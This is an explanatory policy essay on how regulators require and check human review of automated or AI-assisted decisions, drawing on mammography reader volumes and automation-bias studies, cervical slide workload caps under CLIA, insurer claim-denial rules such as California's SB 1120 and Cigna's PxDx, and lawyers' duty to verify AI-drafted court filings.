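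This greatly helps a service that has only six readers. A service with 12 must either concentrate the work on six people, with no one in reserve when two of them retire, or spread the work across all 12 and breach the guidance. New readers would also find it harder to accumulate cases. The minimum was meant to protect quality, but here it pushes the service towards a smaller workforce that is harder to replace.

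American clinics don't yet face this problem, because a physician must interpret every mammogram, with or without AI. If the law changed and software could clear normal examinations alone, small clinics would be affected first. Two physicians who split 2,400 examinations evenly over 24 months read 1,200 each. If software cleared 40% of the examinations, each would read 720, fewer than the 960 needed to stay qualified. One could stay qualified by taking most of the work, but the clinic would then have no qualified physician whenever that person was away.

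Lawmakers could respond by lowering the required number of examinations. There is a reasonable argument for this, because the examinations that remain after AI sorting contain a higher proportion of cancers, and 500 of them might teach a reader more than 960 ordinary ones. Nobody set the existing thresholds with that mix in mind. Lowering them would still be risky if practice maintains skill, as experience with colonoscopy suggests. Lawmakers could also count supervised practice on old cases towards the requirement.

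Even if physicians examine as many mammograms as before, the count may come to measure something different. A physician gets credit for one examination whether she studies the mammogram before looking at the software's marks or just looks at the marks and agrees. US rules limit how many cell-sample slides one person may examine, to prevent too much work per reviewer. The mammography rules set only a minimum, so a physician who rushes through 20,000 examinations a year easily satisfies them.

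### Experience and automation bias

Experience helps radiologists resist wrong advice, but less than one might hope. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists time to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

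| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only when the software was right would conclude that junior radiologists were as good as senior ones. With wrong suggestions, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as beginners but still got over half the ratings wrong. That group had only five readers, so the exact figure is uncertain. The drop between the two columns reflects both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

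Later studies suggest that experience is a poor basis for choosing reviewers. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who interpreted chest X-rays with and without AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI. The AI's accuracy mattered a great deal, and its errors made radiologists' answers less accurate. This is compatible with the mammography result, because a senior reader can be better at rejecting bad advice and still gain little from good advice. But it means that a rule requiring, say, ten years in the specialty wouldn't reliably select people who work well with AI.

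Explanations on the screen don't solve the problem either. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave AI advice on chest X-rays to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, while others saw a more general explanation of the system. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked area were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking an area on the image makes the advice more convincing, evidently even when the advice is wrong.

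Radiologists who saw AI scores did very well in MASAI, and these results differ mostly because the AI was wrong more often. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30% of the later cases to see how readers would react, whereas a good screening product errs far less often. MASAI measured the whole arrangement in ordinary use, including readers' mistakes under the software's influence, so it better shows what happens to patients when the software works. The experiments are more informative about what happens when the software stops working, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner. That is when the clinician is most needed as a safeguard, but also when clinicians seem least dependable.

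Human review might work better if clinicians form their own judgment before they see the software's. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI. If a radiologist using it judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists had already reached a view when an alert appeared, so they could compare it with the software's. However, the software also labelled many examinations as normal in advance, and radiologists saw those labels before they read the images.

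## Cervical smear screening in the United States: a legal limit on each reviewer's workload

US federal law limits how many cervical smear slides one person may examine in a day, whereas the mammography rules set only a minimum. A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist, the doctor who makes the diagnosis. Most slides are normal, but if a tired cytotechnologist overlooks the few abnormal cells on one that isn't, nobody may notice until the woman falls ill.

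The limit followed a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Walt Bogdanich's "Lax Laboratories", which reported that errors by overworked laboratories caused the Pap test to miss much cervical cancer. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the next year. The detailed rules took effect in September 1992, according to the *Informational Supplement* from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme.

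### One hundred slides a day

Screeners need recognised training, certification or experience, and a state licence where their state requires one. The federal regulation, in the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, allows them to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. A screener who examines 100 slides in eight hours spends an average of 4.8 minutes on each. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. The limit applies to the person, so slides examined at different laboratories count towards the same total.

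Most screeners are supposed to have a lower limit. Each laboratory's technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, must set a personal maximum for every screener based on the screener's performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The regulation forbids laboratories from using 100 as a performance target.

The laboratory must re-examine some slides to judge performance. Before it reports the results, a second qualified person must review at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists judged negative, including some from women at higher risk. A supervisor also confirms every abnormal smear. When a woman is found to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine any negative smears it still holds from her previous five years.

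As an invented example, suppose a screener judges 75 slides a day negative and works 120 days in six months. Rescreening 10% of those 9,000 slides means checking 900. If one in 200 of her negatives is wrong, a perfect second reader would find four or five mistakes. That is little evidence for setting a screener's workload limit, but the EU AI Act doesn't require deployers to collect even that much about the people who oversee their AI systems.

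The cap also makes a shortage of screeners harder to hide. A laboratory whose screeners have all reached their maximum can't take on more slides by shortening each check. It must hire more screeners, send slides elsewhere or let them wait, and doctors will notice the wait. It must also record how many slides each person examined and for how many hours, so an inspector can check whether anyone exceeded the cap.

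The personal limits are the weaker part of the rule because the supervisor who sets them works for the laboratory, which wants the slides finished. In 2010 the FDA warned that supervisors were not setting these limits as the law required.

### An annual test for every reader

CLIA also calls for periodic checks of each individual's proficiency, although national testing began only in 2005. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires everyone who examines cervical slides to take an annual test, normally of 10 slides in two hours, and score at least 90%.

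Someone who fails takes another 10-slide test. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide remedial training and have someone re-examine every cervical slide the person reads until that person passes a 20-slide test. After a third failure, the person must stop examining cervical slides until they complete at least 35 hours of further education and pass another 20-slide test.

The table compares the first national results, from the *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*, with the latest in CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*. It omits 21 temporary staff whom the 2005 results list separately.

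| | Tested in 2005 | Passed first test in 2005 | Tested in 2025 | Pass rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 6,530 | 93% | 3,939 | 97% |
| Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist | 5,812 | 90% | 4,413 | 97% |
| Pathologists working without one | 468 | 67% | 183 | 84% |

Pathologists who worked without a cytotechnologist were much more likely to fail, even though pathologists have far more medical training than cytotechnologists. Finding a few abnormal cells on a slide is a different skill from diagnosing them. A rule based on medical credentials would not have revealed their higher failure rate.

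The test removes few people permanently. In 2005, 1,177 people failed the first round, but only 110 failed the second and eight failed the third. About 100 of those who failed a round didn't take the next one, and some of them may have stopped screening.

Ten slides are also too few to measure a person's accuracy precisely. If each answer were simply right or wrong, a person who judges 80% of slides correctly would still pass 38% of the time, while one who judges 95% correctly would fail 9% of the time. People also know they are being tested, so the test can't measure how carefully they look at the ninetieth slide of an ordinary workday.

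### Counting slides that a machine has partly read

Machines complicated the workload limit long before current AI. Faison (2012) described one example, Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, to a federal advisory committee. Its software selects 22 small areas of a slide, called fields of view, and the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide only if she sees something abnormal in them.

When the FDA approved that system in 2003, it allowed up to 200 slides a day, and it later set a limit of 170 for a competing machine, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Laboratories found the rules confusing and counted in different ways. In 2010 the FDA and CMS settled on a single formula, as Gagnon (2012) recounts:

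0.5 × slides seen only in selected fields + 1 × slides reviewed only in full + 1.5 × slides seen both ways ≤ 100

The number of slides a screener may legally review in a day therefore depends on how often the screener needs to look further. The table shows the calculation for two days on which the machine has processed every slide.

| | Few full reviews | Many full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Slides seen only in selected fields | 140 (count as 70) | 80 (count as 40) |
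| Slides then reviewed in full | 20 (count as 30) | 40 (count as 60) |
| Total towards the limit | 100 | 100 |
| Slides actually finished | 160 | 120 |
| Average time per slide over eight hours | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |

The formula sensibly allows more time for difficult slides, but each additional full review lowers the day's legal total by two slides. A laboratory therefore gets more slides from a screener who seldom suspects a problem, and a manager who looks only at output could mistake her for a better screener. Rescreening is supposed to catch this, but it covers as little as 10% of negative cases.

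Professional bodies thought these limits were too high. Birdsong (2012), presenting for a group of professional societies, asked regulators to reassess the standards for automated screening by their effect on sensitivity, meaning the share of abnormal slides that screeners detect. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories average fewer than 70 slides per screener a day. The reasoning is that screeners who hurry will miss more, and the machine doesn't remove that risk because they still have to recognise any abnormal cell in the 22 fields.

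Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the numbers wouldn't be enough. A cytotechnologists' society wanted more flexibility. Roberson (2012), presenting its position, pointed out that the 100-slide rule predated automated screening. Both complaints are reasonable, since a fixed number can be too high for one technology and too low for the next.

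### Newer AI readers

In January 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system, which scans the whole slide and uses AI to select a gallery of cell images for the reviewer. The instructions for use, Hologic's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), require a qualified person to look at every image, because the software doesn't rank them. A reviewer who is still uncertain should examine the glass slide under a microscope.

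The federal regulation sets no separate limit for AI readers, and the 2010 formula covered only the two systems then on the market. The regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions, and CMS has accepted limits above 100 for devices that show only part of a slide, if the instructions state such a limit. The legal workload for a new device therefore depends partly on instructions that its manufacturer writes and the FDA reviews. Under Hologic's instructions, the technical supervisor sets individual limits for people who use Genius.

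Hologic tested the system at four laboratories, where three teams, each with a cytotechnologist and a pathologist, read the same slides by microscope and later with AI. With AI, they detected 89.1% of slides with low-grade lesions or worse, compared with 84.7% by microscope. They correctly cleared 91.7% of the other slides, down from 94.1%. Detection rose from 72.6% to 89.7% at one laboratory but fell from 93.1% to 85.9% at another, so an average improvement doesn't guarantee that a particular laboratory will benefit.

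More than a third of the slides in the trial were abnormal, far more than a screening laboratory normally sees, so the trial measured accuracy under conditions that help reviewers stay alert. Setting a workload limit requires evidence about what reviewers miss after hours of mostly normal slides. Regulators don't always ask for such evidence when a device changes. The FDA (2016) considered the changes in an updated version of the ThinPrep imager minor and required no new workload studies.

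The 100-slide limit was still in force in August 2026. In July, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on modernising the laboratory rules. According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026), the agencies asked how laboratories check AI that helps interpret slides, and whether companies that handle only images or data need their own CLIA certificates. They had not proposed a new rule.

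### Fewer screeners

Everyone who examines cervical slides must take the annual test, so the number of people who take it is a good guide to how many do the work. Between 2005 and 2025, that number fell by 40% for cytotechnologists and by 27% for pathologists. These figures don't show how many hours those people work or how many posts are vacant.

Demand has fallen as well. American guidelines no longer recommend a smear every year, and many women can instead be tested every five years for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. If a laboratory tests for the virus first, it needs to examine cells only from women who test positive. A smaller workforce may therefore be enough, so the fall in the number of workers doesn't by itself prove a shortage.

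But the work may not shrink as quickly as the number of smears. Women with HPV are more likely to have abnormal cells, so more of their slides need a full review. In the table above, a screener's legal limit is 160 slides with the first mix and 120 with the second. If a laboratory's caseload fell by a quarter while its slides shifted from the first mix to the second, it would need as many screeners as before.

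Fewer routine smears also give trainees less to practise on, and a shrinking occupation is harder to recommend to a student. CLIA requires laboratories to have enough qualified cytotechnologists, but it doesn't pay for training places or oblige laboratories to take trainees. When the qualification rules were new, CMS (1994) protected supply by giving existing staff more time to gain the two years' experience that some routes required. This kept experienced screeners in work but didn't train new ones.

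A recent change has made the existing workforce harder to share. Since 23 March 2026, CMS has no longer let people review digital cytology images away from a certified laboratory, a decision it announced in September 2025. The College of American Pathologists' guide *CMS action on remote sign-out raises questions. Here are the answers* explains that the CLIA statute requires all cytology screening to take place on a certified laboratory's premises. The American Society for Clinical Pathology disputes that reading and in February 2026 asked CMS to reconsider (ASCP, 2026).

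Eight organisations had already objected in a joint letter, the Association for Pathology Informatics' *Continuation of Remote Digital Cytology Review under CLIA Enforcement Discretion* (2025). They argued that the specimen never leaves the laboratory when someone views its image elsewhere, and that rural areas depend on remote reviewers. They also cited a projected national shortage of pathologists and cytotechnologists, but gave no figures. Some signatories promote digital pathology and so have an interest in the outcome. Even so, a rural laboratory without a cytotechnologist can't easily use one with spare time elsewhere unless she works at a certified site.

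States can set stricter limits than the federal government, but New York may soon relax its own. It currently allows 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 for a screener with a good record and the laboratory director's written approval. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the general maximum to 100, without stating a reason. Supervisors would still have to set a limit for each screener. If they all allowed the new maximum, four screeners could do the work that now takes five, but they would have 4.8 minutes for each slide instead of 6.

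## Insurance denials in the United States: a licensed clinician must decide

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment that they consider medically unnecessary. They judge this through utilisation review, which can happen before treatment (prior authorisation), during it or afterwards. Insurers have long used decision trees to approve routine requests, and newer systems learn from past claims to predict what a plan will cover, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). In a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% used AI or machine learning for a range of tasks, including prior authorisation. Doctors now use AI to prepare requests and patients use it to write appeals, which may give insurers' reviewers more work.

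The law concentrates on denials because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Long before they passed laws about AI, many states required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer could reject it on medical grounds. These rules specify the reviewer's profession but, unlike the rules for cervical smear slides, don't limit how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day.

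### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, signed denials. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds over each.

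One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor ordered a $350 blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found that it had been necessary. The second Cigna doctor had reviewed the case individually and still got it wrong, so giving Cigna's doctors more time might not have been enough without a reviewer independent of the insurer.

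Cigna replied that PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it can't deny anyone care because it runs after treatment. The company said the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, matches codes without algorithms or AI, and sends mismatches to medical directors for review. A doctor who entered the wrong code can resubmit the claim.

Some of this is persuasive, since a claim with the wrong code may need a clerk's correction more than a doctor's judgement. But a 94% approval rate can still leave a great many denials. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months. Cigna also told van Terheyden, over a doctor's signature, that his test wasn't medically necessary. A review of 1.2 seconds is too short for a medical decision, though the decision didn't need a doctor if it was only about codes.

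### What a real review would have taken

The table shows how many physicians Cigna would have needed to review 300,000 denials in two months if each had 250 hours for reviewing in that time. The 250-hour figure is invented.

| Average time per denial | Physician hours | Physicians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 200 |

One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to ProPublica. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At one minute each, they would have taken 2,017 hours, more than the 1,416 hours in those two months.

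Every one of these denials could carry a licensed physician's name, so a rule about who decides can be fully satisfied even if nobody reviews the claims. Because a licence shows only that the physician could judge a claim, checking whether the physician did so requires measuring the time spent on the file or testing the decisions.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to PxDx and estimated that this would produce about 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that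 price, processing the nerve test denials would have cost more than they saved.

Requiring genuine review thus protects patients partly by making small denials unprofitable. But insurers will then pay for some useless tests, and Muney argues that everyone gains when they don't. A short review might still be affordable, since ten minutes of a physician's time at a hypothetical $150 an hour would cost $25, leaving most of the $135 saving.

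### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they alleged that Cigna's physicians used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The judge narrowed the case in March 2025. He rejected some claims as filed too late and accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Two plaintiffs remained after another left the case by agreement in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

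By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs planned to ask in October for permission to represent a wider class of patients. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. The court has not yet decided whether signing denials in batches was lawful.

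### California's SB 1120

California responded to automated denials with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The state already had a rule on who could deny care, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) keeps that rule, under which only a licensed physician, or a licensed healthcare professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The wording doesn't make fully clear whether physicians must also be competent in those issues, so the rule might allow an orthopaedic surgeon to refuse a cancer drug.

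SB 1120 added that an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The phrase "other software tool" covers an insurer's code matching even if the insurer argues that it isn't an algorithm. The law also covers reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx operates.

The most important addition is that the clinician who decides must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A licensed physician who signs without opening the file would breach this duty. California's privacy rules on automated decisions similarly require a reviewer to analyse the relevant information.

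SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require insurers to record how long one took. It does set deadlines, normally five business days for a request made before or during treatment, and 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. These deadlines give an overloaded insurer a legal reason to hurry its physicians.

Unlike a laboratory with too many slides, an insurer short of physicians can lawfully reduce the review work by approving more requests, because the rule on who may decide restricts only denials and modifications. Whether it does so depends on how much the extra approvals cost and how likely it is to get caught denying requests without review.

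When an insurer denies a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call to find out whether that person knows the case. A medical director who signs 60,000 denials a month couldn't know many of them well enough to discuss them.

### How other states define the reviewer

Nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF. Other states have since passed such laws. The table draws on KFF and, for Arizona, on *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026). For the 2026 laws, it draws on *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (PYMNTS, 2026).

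| State | Reviewer for a denial | Limit on reliance on software |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona (passed 2025) | Healthcare provider | Provider must review independently |
| Illinois | "Clinical peer" | An automated process can't be the sole basis |
| Georgia (from January 2027) | Review must involve a "clinical peer" | AI can't supersede the peer's judgement |
| Utah (from January 2027) | Healthcare professional | Professional must use independent medical judgement |
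| Washington (passed 2026) | Licensed or qualified health professional | AI can't be the sole basis |

A clinical peer is generally someone in the same or a similar field as the clinicians who treat the condition. This is the strictest credential in the table and the hardest to staff, because an insurer that wants to refuse a child's heart operation may have to find a paediatric heart specialist. Utah has the strictest independence requirement, though inspectors may find independence as hard to verify as effective oversight under the EU AI Act.

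Silverboard and colleagues don't describe any requirement in the 2026 laws to record how long a reviewer spends on a case. Maryland comes closest to collecting useful evidence. Insurers there must report every quarter how many denials they issued, for what kinds of service, and whether they used AI or other software. The state's insurance commissioner may investigate a significant rise in denials. If insurers also had to report how many clinicians signed the denials, the commissioner could calculate the average caseload and spot another caseload of 60,000 denials a month.

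Some of these laws wouldn't have applied to PxDx. Washington's and Alabama's rules on AI concern prior authorisation, whereas Cigna's doctors rejected claims after treatment. Indiana's 2026 law goes beyond prior authorisation. It prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for reducing a claim to a cheaper billing code unless a healthcare professional reviews the patient's medical record.

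### Medicare and the WISeR pilot

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, requires private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans to have a healthcare professional review any denial based on medical necessity. The insurers also can't rely on software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. KFF reports a similar rule for private plans in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, where "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny a service.

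Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorisation until January 2026, when CMS began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Patients there need it for more than a dozen procedures, and technology companies use AI to help handle the requests. Hanson says in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial.

CMS pays these companies a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, so they have a financial reason to deny quickly. To counter this, CMS takes away a company's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and reduces its pay for poor quality scores. The appeal penalty is weak if few patients appeal. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials. At that rate, 285,000 of every 300,000 denials would go unchallenged.

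The pilot soon developed a backlog. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the contractor in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three days. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health in Washington. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain such records. According to its article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm.

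Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which don't establish that patients lost necessary care or that clinicians were in short supply. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and described a difficult start. Zyter, the contractor in Arizona, blamed technical problems that it said hadn't affected clinical review. However, a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved, and that hospitals had added staff to handle the paperwork.

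In 2026, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal of the pilot, and a House committee's spending bill that would have defunded it stalled.

### Who falls outside the state laws

Many people with insurance through an employer get no protection from state rules on reviewers. Under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, state insurance law generally doesn't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with employer insurance. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* puts the number of people outside state law at 156 million, but that figure appears to include people whose employers buy ordinary insurance, which states can regulate.

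ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the government hasn't explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) says patients have little ability to obtain coverage they are entitled to, because ERISA offers limited remedies and overrides state law.

Congress may also override state AI laws in general. The Trump administration has proposed this, and a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override them by itself. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override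 them, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026).

The effect on insurance would depend on how Congress defined an AI law and whether it exempted consumer protection. The administration's framework suggests a partial exemption. California's older rule that only licensed clinicians can deny claims doesn't mention AI, so it might well survive. The duty to consider the patient's history and circumstances would be more vulnerable because it is in the part of SB 1120 about AI. California could then still require a licensed clinician to make the denial, but lose its clearest requirement that the clinician review the case.

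### Reviewers and enforcement

There is little public evidence on how many physicians review claims for insurers or how many more the new laws will require. Muney's remark about hiring suggests that Cigna would have needed far more, but he was explaining why it preferred not to hire them, which doesn't prove that they were unavailable. If Cigna had hired the 200 physicians in the table, some would probably have come from clinics, because insurers recruit from the same profession that treats patients.

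There is also little evidence on enforcement. California's health plan regulator must check compliance with SB 1120 during its periodic on-site surveys and can fine a plan for each failure. Guidance from the state's other insurance regulator, the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (May 2025), restates who may decide but sets no standard for how long a review should take. Georgia's and Utah's laws don't apply until 2027. Stateline notes that large insurers can easily afford the fines that states do impose.

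Regulators have acted against bulk denials under older law. According to KFF, the federal Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims without assessing medical necessity in each case, and the settlement created a fund to compensate patients. The allegations didn't necessarily involve AI.

In May 2023 a congressional committee also asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorisation and won about 80% of those appeals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the denials that nobody appealed were probably sounder on average. A regulator could check this by having independent physicians re-examine a random sample of them, much as laboratories rescreen some of the slides they have judged negative.

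## Lawyers who must verify AI-generated court filings

In March 2023, a New York lawyer named Peter LoDuca signed a court filing that cited several decisions no court had issued. His colleague Steven Schwartz had researched it with ChatGPT for a passenger who said a serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight. LoDuca checked the style and grammar but didn't read any of the cases. After the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the decisions, the two men stood by the filing for more than two months. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that both had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000.

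The filing did have a qualified signer. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so LoDuca, who was, signed it. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years, who had trusted ChatGPT. Schwartz knew he could look up citations on free websites. He searched for one of the invented cases, couldn't find it, and thought it might be unpublished.

### The duties behind a signature

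Castel could punish them without a rule about AI because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and motion in a federal civil case. By presenting the document, the lawyer vouches for it after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in Richmond, 2025). According to the text on the website of EDRM, a legal technology organisation, legal contentions must also have support in existing law or in a non-frivolous argument for changing it. A law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

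An honest belief that a filing is accurate isn't enough if a reasonable inquiry would have corrected it. In the US Supreme Court case *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991), a publisher had accused a rival of copying ten directory listings that supposedly contained deliberate errors. A judge's law clerk called the businesses and found within an hour that nine of the ten listings contained no error. Appeals courts have their own rules but can apply a similar test. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer over seven cases that ChatGPT had invented and did not ask whether she had acted in bad faith.

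Professional rules add duties that regulators can enforce against a lawyer's licence. Most US states base theirs on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.1 requires competence. Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court, and requires the lawyer to correct one already made. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers, and non-lawyers such as paralegals, meet the same standards.

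A law licence qualifies a lawyer to verify filings on almost every subject. Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and he was unfamiliar with the bankruptcy question on which his argument depended. Radiologists must keep reading mammograms to stay qualified to read them, but lawyers have no comparable minimum, so no rule beyond the general duty of competence barred Schwartz from writing the brief or LoDuca from signing it.

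### How much checking is enough

In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, though state regulators often follow the ABA. It sets no fixed amount of checking, which "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", in a passage quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. ("GAI" is the committee's abbreviation for generative AI.)

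A lawyer who asks a chatbot for ideas may need to check very little. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise hundreds of contracts may not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. But before filing anything in court, she must review the AI's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors. The committee said those errors include misleading arguments and the omission of a controlling decision, so she must do more than confirm that the cited cases exist.

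The opinion also allows lighter checking of tools designed for legal work, especially if the lawyer has good experience with them. An article in the National Law Review calls this "precisely the wrong guidance", because developers keep changing their products and a tool that was accurate last week may not be accurate now. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research products, although current versions are probably better.

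The criticism is weaker for court filings, where the opinion separately requires lawyers to review the citations. It is stronger for contracts and letters of advice, which a judge or opponent might not examine until something has gone wrong.

### Certificates, disclosure and reminders

Some judges added requirements to lawyers' existing duties. Before Judge Castel held his hearing, Judge Brantley Starr of Texas had already ordered lawyers to file certificates about generative AI, according to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023). Other courts asked lawyers to disclose their use of AI or reminded them of their existing duties.

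| Kind of order | Example from 2023 | What the lawyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Judge Starr, Northern District of Texas | Certify that AI drafted nothing, or that a human will check what it drafted against print reports or a traditional legal database |
| Disclosure with a certificate | Judge Baylson, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | State that they used AI, and certify that they have verified every citation |
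| Reminder | Local rule, Eastern District of Texas | Review and verify computer-generated content, as existing duties already require |

A certificate that a human has checked a filing mostly repeats what a lawyer's signature already means under Rule 11, and a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it may well sign the certificate the same way. But the certificate does remind lawyers of the check just before they file, and a lawyer who has signed one can't later plead ignorance of the risk of AI errors.

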